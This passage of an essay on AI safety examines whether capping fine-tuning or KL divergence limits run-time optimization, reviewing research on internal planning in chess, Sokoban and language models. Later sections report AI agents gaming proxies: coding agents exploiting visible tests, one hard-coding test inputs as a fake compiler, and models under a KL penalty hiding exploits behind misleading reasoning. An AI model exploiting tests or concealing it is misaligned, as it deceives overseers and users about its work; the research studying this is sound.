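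Wang and colleagues used only one training problem, but they trained on it heavily, sampling 1,024 answers at every step. The model mastered the sail problem within 100 steps, but its scores on other problems kept improving for over a thousand more. After about 1,400 steps and 1.4 million answers, its reasoning about the sail had degenerated into multilingual gibberish, though it still reasoned intelligibly about the test problems. Because P grows with the number of steps, the tiny dataset did not keep P small.

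Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from some problems, and from the full dataset, to the model learning the expected answer format. Training with no reward, only a bonus for varied output, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points. However, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved a model's performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects worked even better.

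Reinforcement learning can work with small updates because its rewards carry little information. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most about one bit per answer. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each therefore supplies at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 update to the eight-billion-parameter Llama model it tested has 3 million adjustable numbers, more than enough to store those bits. In the company's experiments, models trained with rank-1 updates learned mathematics as well as fully fine-tuned models did. In a larger experiment on a Qwen model, both low-rank and full training taught the model to backtrack and check its own work.

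By the same reckoning, the 5.3 million answers used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits. Pretraining now covers tens of trillions of tokens. If each token supplies about one bit, pretraining provides over a million times as much information as that reinforcement learning run. This ratio makes it plausible that most of the optimization needed to produce a search would happen during pretraining, although information received isn't the same as optimization applied.

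In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the update much further. Their method derives a few fixed directions of change from each of the model's weight matrices. Training adjusts only a short list of numbers that set how far to move in each direction, and all the matrices can share the same list. Training 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

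The GSM8K gain may be much smaller than it sounds, because a table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% and the trained one at 91.8%. The gain is clearer on harder tests. The average score over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when training adjusted only 13 numbers, and to 55.2% when it could adjust all 7.6 billion weights. The 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from training all the weights.

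Twenty-six bytes is far too little to hold a new search algorithm, since even the search code assumed in the previous section takes 300 bytes. If the trained model searches, the algorithm must have been there before the update, and the update can only have switched it on or made the model use it more. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers.

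Supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached only 83% on GSM8K. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform as well, and all the tests were in mathematics. But larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones to get within 5% of full training's performance. If that trend continues, a cap on the size of an update will become weaker as models grow.

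Reinforcement learning changes relatively few weights even when nobody limits it. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten models before and after reinforcement learning and found that about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. Supervised fine-tuning had changed at least 85%. They think reinforcement learning changes so few because the model learns from text close to what it already writes. A KL penalty made little difference to how many weights changed.

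Training left 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights unchanged, but the model has 671 billion weights, so about 94 billion changed. The changes were also spread over nearly every direction in each weight matrix, so a low cap on the rank of the updates would have ruled out these particular ones. The success of rank-1 training suggests that such a cap would still have allowed other updates that work equally well.

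### A few decisive words

In the models that researchers have examined, small changes to the weights leave next-token probabilities nearly the same at most positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared these probabilities in 32-billion-parameter Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning. They had barely moved at 83% of positions in one model's answers and at 98% in another's. Where they had moved, training had mostly reranked tokens that were already likely under the original model.

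Those few positions accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The team had the original model write answers but substituted the trained model's token at some of the places where the two disagreed most. Fewer than 40 substitutions per answer raised the original model's score on the 2024 AIME from about 8% to about 25%, the trained model's level. Substituting fewer than 30 of the original model's tokens into each of the trained model's answers lowered the trained model's score to 8%.

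*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a smaller model and 120 AIME problems. Substituting about 4% of the untrained model's tokens achieved 90.5% of the gain from training. Just making the untrained model begin each answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, achieved 35% of the gain. The substitutions nearly doubled the average answer length, from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens.

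Changing a few dozen choices can trigger long reasoning while barely raising the average divergence per token. This is another reason to set the divergence budget for the whole episode.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new ways to reason or makes them use old ones more reliably. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than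 its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to the 25 hardest word problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The pattern was similar in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test by chance.

Later work has mostly agreed. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its single-attempt success rate by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each at least once in 64 attempts.

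There is also evidence that training can add new ability. The same paper found that short training mostly fixed the format of answers, but that 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even under lenient marking that ignored format. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, in which success over 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while success on single attempts kept climbing. The paper concludes that training first extends what the model can do and then makes it reliable, although it describes the early gains as unlocking abilities that were dormant after pretraining. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions can add new patterns of reasoning, so the thousand-example experiments may have added some ability as well as bringing out what was already there.

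Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the original agent would never succeed, however many times it tried. A language model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability would eventually produce any solution that fits within its length limit, so by this standard training could never teach it a new ability. In practice, it matters more how rarely the original model succeeds.

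That rate also determines how much divergence training needs. By the event bound, making a success certain takes at least 4.2 nats if it originally happens once in 64 attempts, and at least 6.9 nats if it happens once in 1,024. A budget of 10 nats per episode would therefore do little to stop training from bringing out abilities that researchers can find by repeated sampling, including harmful ones such as working out how to edit the tests.

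### Doubts about the tests and the models

Much of this evidence comes from Qwen models on public mathematics problems, some of which may have been in the pretraining data. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main reinforcement learning experiments because Qwen's developers had pretrained their models on data that improves mathematical performance, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's unusual response to tiny updates may come from having been trained on similar examples. A model that had memorised a solution would need very little training to start reciting it, and reciting it would involve no search.

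Contamination probably doesn't explain all of the gains. Wang and colleagues also saw substantial gains from one example on a Llama model. Ye and colleagues tested their model on recent Chinese examinations to reduce the risk of leaked answers, and its score on the 2024 national high school competition rose from 27.3% to 75.4%. Muennighoff and colleagues removed test questions from their own training examples, but nobody outside Alibaba can do the same for Qwen's pretraining data. The safest conclusion is that small updates can bring out a lot of ability in some well-prepared models. The amount depends on the model, and there is little evidence outside mathematics.

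Higher scores show that a limit on fine-tuning is a poor guide to how capable the resulting model will be, but not that the model is searching. Its longer answers could come from learned habits of calculation and checking.

### What each reading means for a training limit

If fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities, the starting model largely determines how strong run-time optimization can become. A cap on steps, examples or rank then affects how reliably the model uses its abilities much more than which abilities it has. A developer relying on such a cap would need to test the limits of the starting model's abilities by sampling it many times and fine-tuning a copy on good examples. Observing its ordinary behaviour would not be enough, because the Qwen models looked mediocre at mathematics before fine-tuning, and a small intervention was enough to reveal greater ability.

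If longer training does build new abilities, capping its length prevents those that take thousands of steps to develop. The cap may help less if new abilities appear early, as they did in *Ring-Zero*, because a model whose training stopped at that point would still have them and would mainly be less reliable.

In both cases, a cap offers more protection when the starting model is weaker, like the older of the two Qwen models that Ye and colleagues trained. A developer who limits the fine-tuning of a 2026 model usually starts from a model that has already had far more of the training needed to produce a run-time optimizer.

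## Whether trained networks plan internally

Learned habits of calculation and checking could explain the exam scores in the previous section, so Premise 4 needs evidence from inside the networks. It also needs an answer to the theoretical objection that training may put little pressure on networks to search at all.

### Whether training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues gave two main reasons to expect trained networks to search. One is that a search is a compact way to store a complicated policy. Chess, Go and shogi have far too many positions for a list of good moves, but one short strategy, a tree search guided by rules of thumb, plays well in all of them. The other reason, which they express in a toy model, is that a search generalises better to new situations. In 2019 they thought a network that played chess well without added search would plausibly have had to learn to search.

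Ivan Vendrov disputed the first reason in a 2022 essay, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. Human programmers value short programs because their time costs more than a computer's. Gradient descent instead selects the weights that give the best answers within a fixed amount of computation and memory, which does little to favor short descriptions. Vendrov's example is a network with 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. If such a network searches, every candidate it examines uses computation that could have improved a direct guess. Vendrov concluded that training is much less likely to produce search than people commonly believed, and might produce a loose bundle of heuristics instead.

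The essay allows for exceptions such as randomised mazes, which have few patterns for a shortcut to exploit, so a network would lose little by searching them. The argument also doesn't cover controllers, which steer without comparing options. One commenter objected that checking options one by one is only the crudest kind of search, and that better general-purpose methods, like people, spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. Vendrov agreed that a person might evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, but called this "not very search-like". Much of the disagreement was therefore about what the word "search" means. A planner that considers thirty well-chosen plans could push a proxy further than one that considers a thousand random ones.

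Vendrov's argument seems weakest for language models that reason in writing. The amount of computation is fixed per token, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses 10,000 times as much as one that answers in a single token. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training doesn't penalise the extra computation.

In a discussion of the 2019 paper, Rohin Shah argued that heuristics alone, without search, can reach any level of performance. He suspected that if a network seemed to run something like a tree search, a larger network with the same training would not.

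Another participant replied with a game designed to defeat heuristics. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string. After each turn, the game replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a code that changes unpredictably with any change to the string. The first player wins if the code's first binary digit is 1 after ten turns. Players can't tell from the string who is winning, so the practical way to choose a move is to work through the possible continuations, of which there are at most 1,024. Shah accepted the example and limited his claim to "realistic" tasks, which he said he didn't yet know how to define. He later wondered whether a network could learn a one-player version, if only by memorising it.

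Debugging is somewhere between the two. Most bugs resemble ones that a trained model has encountered many times, which favours heuristics. But the effect of a change to an unfamiliar program can be hard to predict without tracing it, which favours working through alternatives. We can't tell from theory whether a coding agent learns heuristics or learns to work through alternatives.

### What counts as evidence of a plan

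As a network processes an input, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict something from these activations, such as the network's next five moves. A successful probe doesn't prove that the network plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

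Better evidence comes from changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. Even this may show only that the network represents something about the future, or that it forms a single plan and follows it. Search, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, also requires the network to compare candidates.

### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the tree search. It chose each move in a single pass and still had a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

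They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, because such puzzles are more likely to require looking ahead. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could test whether the activations for the square where the rook will land affect its choice of the knight move.

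For each puzzle, they changed the position slightly so that the best move was different. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the network's pass over the original. At one of the middle layers, doing this to the square where the third move lands reduced the correct move's odds enough to take a 50% probability down to 13%. Doing it to the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, would take it down only to about 37%.

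They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for similar probes on a network with random weights.

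These experiments show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play. They chose puzzles that favour looking ahead. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the remaining puzzles, so part of the mechanism may be specific to sacrifices.

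Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the finding, reporting that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it considers several sequences of moves, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the 2024 tests on puzzles whose solutions the network seems to "forget", and concluded that learned priors override its look-ahead. A network can therefore look ahead correctly and still play the move its priors favour.

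Vendrov had tentatively expected that the network in AlphaZero, the earlier program that Leela resembles, did not search by itself. The results for Leela are evidence against this, but Leela's training was unusually favourable to look-ahead because the network learned to imitate the output of an earlier version that ran a tree search. Pretraining a language model is similar in that much of the text it learns to predict comes from people who planned what they wrote.

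### Competing routes in a puzzle game

In the game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban well after ordinary reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner and no model of the game's rules. The network has a memory that persists between moves, and the most-studied version makes three passes through its three main layers before each move.

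Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on the activations for each square of the grid. The probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Across the grid, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

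To test whether the routes control the agent, they built levels that it could solve by a short route, which it normally took, or a long one. They then added a signal meaning "never" to the activations along the short route, and a direction signal at the start of the long one. When they did this at the last layer, the agent took the long route itself in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. With random signals of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

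The agent builds its routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. If a route turns out to be impossible, the agent drops it and forms another. It did the same when the experimenters added a wall across its route mid-level. When they removed a wall to open a better route, it sometimes kept to the old one. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops searching.

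Extra time improves the agent's plans without any change to its weights. In one set of levels, pushing the nearest box straight onto its target blocks a corridor that has another box at the far end. The agent has to extend its plan back along the whole corridor to discover the mistake. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. To reach the same threshold, it needed one step of enforced waiting when the corridor was 4 squares long, two steps at 10 squares and three at 14.

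Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the same kind of network for longer. Their probe could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Making the network wait six steps at the start raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%, but waiting for more than 16 steps reduced the gain slightly.

Their agent often takes extra time without being forced to. Early in a level, it may walk in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles, and its plan improved faster while it was circling than at similar moments when it wasn't. Ordinary reinforcement learning had therefore produced an agent that adjusts how much run-time computation it uses.

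In that paper, the team reported with low confidence that the agent did not search. They found no record of how good each plan was, and no correlation between the waiting time a level needed and the number of positions a standard search algorithm has to examine. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, an overlapping team (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the weights directly and found that the network stores its plan in grids of numbers, which they call path channels. For example, a high number for a square in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will move down.

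When they erased what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Some of the network's weights extend a route one square at a time. If the route meets an obstacle, negative values travel back along the route and erase it, leaving room for an alternative. If a box has two possible routes, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. When the team cut the connections responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. They found the same kind of competition in four other networks they had trained separately.

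This is evidence that candidates compete inside a network that nobody designed to plan. The 2025 paper calls the agent a "model organism of mesa-optimization", meaning a simple case that researchers can study closely, and presents it as proof that mesa-optimizers exist. That seems fair, although the agent compares only a few partial routes across a small board, and no single part of the network encodes its objective.

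The agent's internal ranking of routes is also an imperfect proxy for its reward, though a harmless one in this game. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but a route's strength in the path channels doesn't reflect its length. The agent still usually takes the shorter route, because shorter routes connect to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

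They also strengthened the planner by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but with this change it could keep longer routes intact and solve a 40 by 40 level. This supports Premise 3, because a change described by one number greatly extended the reach of an existing planner. However, researchers chose that change by hand, and gradient descent might not find one like it.

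### Planned words in language models

Researchers look for planning in language models by looking for words that a model has chosen before it writes them. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). According to Hanna and Ameisen's description of the result, the model was given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It used an internal representation of "rabbit" both to choose the rhyme and to write a line that led up to it. Changing that representation changed the last word and the words before it. The model was therefore working towards a chosen ending, though this doesn't by itself show that it had scored that ending against others.

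Hanna and Ameisen's standard for planning in open models is that a representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later and must also shape the text before it. They tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model can choose correctly between "a" and "an" only if it anticipates the word "accountant". Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and accuracy rose smoothly across the sizes in between.

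In the 14-billion-parameter model, the researchers found internal features that represent the planned word and make "an" more likely. Removing these features made the model less accurate on the "an" cases. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These middle-sized models already had much of the mechanism but often failed to activate it. The starting models in the previous section were similar, though here the researchers changed activations instead of weights.

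Choosing between "a" and "an" requires planning only about one word ahead, and the evidence for longer plans is much weaker. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half of their couplets and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they rarely chose the earlier words in the line to lead up to it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested three families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, just before the model began the second line. In ordinary text, however, probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guesses based on word frequency.

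They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, the second line switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. Just five of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, could account for about 90% of this effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect. These models had information about the rhyme at the line break but instead relied on the last word of the first line throughout. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), but the contrast between the models is clear.

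Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model. The Qwen-3 results show planning becoming stronger with size. Shah's suspicion might suggest the opposite, but it was about tree search, which neither study tests for.

On this evidence, open language models plan only a little within the computation for each token. This is somewhat reassuring about plans that leave no trace in the text, though the best models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones tested. It is less reassuring about a coding agent that reasons in writing, because the agent can compare repairs without holding the whole comparison in its activations at once. Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment, which made a model keep reasoning, is the closest parallel to forcing a network to wait in Sokoban.

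### When planning appears during training

The Sokoban agents provide the most direct evidence about stopping training early, because researchers saved copies of them during training. Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million steps and examined copies saved every million steps for the first 50 million. The agent's representations of its future moves developed mostly at the start of this period. Its ability to improve a plan during extra waiting time also appeared early.

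The clearer a copy's representations were, the more additional levels it solved when it had time to wait, and this benefit became reliable only once the representations were developed enough. After 50 million steps, they were still somewhat less accurate than in the finished agent. A very short run therefore produces an agent whose plans are too poor to help it, but a fifth of the full run is enough to produce most of the ability.

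The longer run by Taufeeque and colleagues shows a similar pattern. They measured the planning effect as the gain from eight steps of waiting. Most of its growth came in the first 70 million of about two billion steps, or 3.5% of the run, and it grew a little more until 200 million. It then stayed level on hard puzzles and slowly shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent was learning when to take time without being forced to. The agent's success rate kept rising long after the planning effect had stopped growing.

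| Training steps | Share of the full run | Ordinary levels solved | Medium-difficulty levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5% | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 25% | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 100% | 99.3% | 76.6% |

If a developer had stopped training at 5% of the run, the agent would have been noticeably weaker but would already have benefited from time to plan. To prevent planning altogether, the developer would have had to stop within the first few percent, when the agent was also much worse at the game.

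The network's planning was more limited when it had less computation for each move. The same team trained a smaller version that makes one pass through a single layer before each move. It also improved when given time to wait, but its plans were much less accurate over long distances. Unlike the larger network, it could not solve levels with longer solutions by waiting longer.

These agents started from random weights, so their early training corresponds more closely to a language model's pretraining than to its fine-tuning. If language models develop similarly, limiting optimization only during fine-tuning would be too late to prevent planning. The evidence that language models develop this way is indirect, because the grammar and rhyme experiments compare models of different sizes instead of following one model through training.

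None of these experiments varied a KL budget, so they can't show whether a tighter budget gives a weaker planner. The Sokoban agent would be good for testing this. Researchers could use an early copy as the reference policy, continue training under several whole-episode KL budgets, and compare how far ahead each agent plans and how much it gains from waiting. The size of the budget and the strength of planning may be only loosely connected, because a KL budget restricts an agent's moves and not the computation behind them.

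## How lightly trained models treat proxies when they run

Premise 5 is that run-time planning pushes proxies to extremes. The Sokoban agents ranked routes by an imperfect proxy, but they could do little harm in a box puzzle. For agents that write code or break into computers, most of the evidence comes from behavioural tests, in which researchers give a model a measurable quantity to increase and see what else changes.

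If a coding agent edits the test file, there are three likely explanations. The edit may be a habit, learned because similar edits earned reward in training. It may be imitation, either of the corner-cutting common in human text or of a pattern from earlier in the same episode. Or the agent may have planned the edit, by working out what the score depends on and choosing an action for that reason. A habit should look much the same across tasks and stop working when someone closes that loophole. Imitation should appear before any reinforcement learning and may continue even when it lowers the score. An agent that plans should tailor its exploit to the checks it faces.

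The difference matters because a training limit can keep fine-tuning from adding bad behaviors, but it preserves the behaviors the starting model already imitates and any ability to plan it already has.

### Pressure on a proxy without any training

Some experiments keep the model's weights fixed, so any new optimization pressure on the proxy must arise at run time. In-context reward hacking occurs when feedback the model reads leads it to raise a proxy at the expense of the real goal, without further training.

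Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. One copy of the model rewrote 23 real applicants' college essays over five rounds, while another copy scored each draft from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. The team also paid people with a humanities background to score every draft by the same criteria.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. People saw steady improvement only in grammar. GPT-4's scores were inflated too, but people rated its later drafts more highly, so the proxy did less damage with the stronger model.

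Much of the inflation seems to have come from the conversation that the author and the judge shared. After several rounds of advice and revision, a higher score is a natural continuation, which is closer to imitation than to planning. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model, but another copy of GPT-3.5 with the same weights gave scores close to the human ones when it was shown only one draft at a time. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge could see different numbers of earlier drafts.

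In another 2024 paper, by a different team whose first author is also named Pan, a model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement. Pan and colleagues report that the tweets also became more toxic, as judged by simulated readers. The toxicity was a side effect on a second goal, not an error in the score, but again no weights changed.

Wahi reports a similar case from a production system that used a language model to judge explanations of defects. After one revision of the system's prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, the judge passed 80.0% of the explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

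Reinforcement learning doesn't always find more exploits than methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compared it with best-of-n sampling on finding loopholes in systems of rules. Reinforcement learning found 61% of the loopholes in historical regulations, and best-of-n found 54%. In fictional regulations, reinforcement learning found 52% and best-of-n found 61%. The paper attributes reinforcement learning's advantage on historical regulations to its continuing to adapt after someone closes a loophole. A developer who forbade all weight updates could still use best-of-n to find more than half of the loopholes, though the developer would be adding that search from outside the model.

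### Agents with a visible test score

Coding agents run their own search, and their proxy is usually a set of tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Each task had a written specification, visible tests that checked one feature at a time, and hidden tests that checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The hidden tests added no new requirements, so the difference between the two pass rates measures how far the visible score overstates the quality of the program.

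Nearly every agent passed almost all of the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones under all three search procedures the team wrapped around it. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those with over 25,000 lines, which means a perfect score on the visible tests and zero on the hidden ones.

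Giving agents more steps to revise their programs did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the 90th-percentile gap often grew. With OpenAI's Codex, the procedure that always kept the version with the best visible score produced the largest gap. With another agent, OpenCode, that procedure did better than a tree search, so the results don't support a simple rule about which kind of search is safest.

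Zhao and colleagues call the entire gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. An inexperienced programmer trying to do the job properly might also write features that work separately but not together. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which suggests a lack of skill more than better planning against the tests. Some cases were much less innocent, such as one agent's "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of the test inputs. That exploit was fitted to a particular set of tests, as one would expect from planning, but humans have long memorised test answers too, so planning isn't the only possible explanation.

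*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates these cases better. It counts a violation only when there is evidence of deliberate exploitation, and puts other unearned passes in a neutral category. Across five agent benchmarks, violations generally became more common with successive model releases, until OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reversed the trend. The comparison is rough, because the agents did not all have the same access to the network or to the projects' version histories. But the reversal is evidence that a more capable model need not exploit its tests more often, and that a model can be better at planning without being more willing to aim its plans at a proxy.

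### Targets and balances

A mild agent should be able to reach a target and stop. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. The four simple tasks were keeping one quantity near a target, keeping two near their targets, harvesting a renewable resource, and dividing effort between two goals with diminishing returns. Each model did 10 runs of 100 steps per task. At every step, it received the full history and a separate score for each objective.

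Both models mostly succeeded with a single target, but with two targets they often behaved sensibly for a while and then drove one quantity far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini started adding to a quantity already above its target of 100 and kept adding larger amounts. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time, and the quantity was 10,984 above the target. Under the task's formulas, the model earned 325 points for consumption at that step and lost 109,840 for exceeding the target.

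In the task with two goals, the models could allocate up to 10 units per step and lost points for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave all 10 to the same goal. The final totals were 1,076 and 154. In the last step, the model earned about 0.9 points for harvesting and lost 460 for imbalance. A hint about the need for balance improved performance but did not eliminate such failures. Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe the patterns they found in individual runs and give no overall failure rates.

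The paper compares these failures to a runaway optimizer, and they are similar in one respect, since a single quantity grows without limit. But no model could game these scores, because the desired behaviour also earned the most points. A planner trying to maximize total reward would have stopped increasing that quantity. The models may have been pursuing a simpler objective, such as "more is better", which is one of the paper's hypotheses.

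Another of its hypotheses, that the models were copying their own recent actions, explains more of the results. In the harvesting task, while the resource stayed at its maximum, GPT-4o mini fell into a cycle of taking 2, 3 and then 4 units, which didn't maximize anything. A KL penalty would do little to stop a model from continuing such a pattern, as with Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher.

Agents can also drift towards a goal that was meant to be temporary. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) had models manage simulated investments, in episodes that could run to 140,000 tokens or more. The longer an agent pursued an intermediate goal, the further its stated goal at the end was from the one it was originally given. Its stated goals generally matched its behaviour. This drift, too, could be the continuation of a long pattern. It means that a model may optimize mildly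 in a short test but harder after a day's work.

### A KL penalty on very hard problems

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested a training limit more directly and described the work on the forum LessWrong. They trained open models, mainly the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, on programming problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. The tests that checked the solutions had three known weaknesses. The researchers described these in the prompt and asked the model not to exploit them, but the reward depended on passing the tests. Some runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.02 and others had none.

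The models learned to exploit the tests either way. A rough calculation shows why the penalty was too weak to prevent this. Suppose the reference policy ignored the request and used an exploit once in a thousand attempts. A trained model that used it every time would add 6.9 nats of divergence, for a penalty of about 0.14, while passing the tests earned 4 points. The training method rescales rewards, so these numbers aren't exactly comparable, but the difference is large. The penalty made up only 2% to 3% of the total training loss.

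The penalty clearly made the models' written reasoning less honest. Without it, the Olmo model usually wrote about the exploit before using it. With the penalty, the model often wrote as though it were trying to solve the problem, then submitted the exploit. This result was consistent over three repeats of the experiment. A Qwen model reasoned misleadingly about 70% of the time even without the penalty, and nearly 100% of the time with it.

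UK AISI favors the explanation that the penalty applies to the reasoning as well as the final code. The reference model rarely writes about exploiting tests, so writing about it increases the divergence. The exploit earns its reward with or without those sentences, so training removes the sentences and keeps the exploit. When the team applied the penalty only to the final code, the rate of misleading reasoning fell by about half. A small extra penalty for misleading reasoning nearly eliminated it, though the team worries that models might learn to satisfy that check too.

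The team calls this investigation preliminary. It ran the Qwen comparison only once, the same three exploits worked on every problem, and nobody outside the leading companies knows whether those companies use such penalties. Even so, the result counts against relying on a KL penalty for safety, because the penalty in this experiment left the bad behaviour in place and hid the evidence of it.

A stronger penalty may help prevent exploitation. In earlier runs, the same team tried β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02 on four models, and all of them learned to exploit the tests at most of these settings. When the team tried values up to 0.1 on the Olmo model, exploitation arose faster and more consistently at lower values. Short training alone does not prevent exploitation. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied exploitation that arose within runs of only 200 steps, with β = 0.001. It used two small models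 with no earlier reinforcement learning with automatic checks, so that the behaviour would come from the new training.

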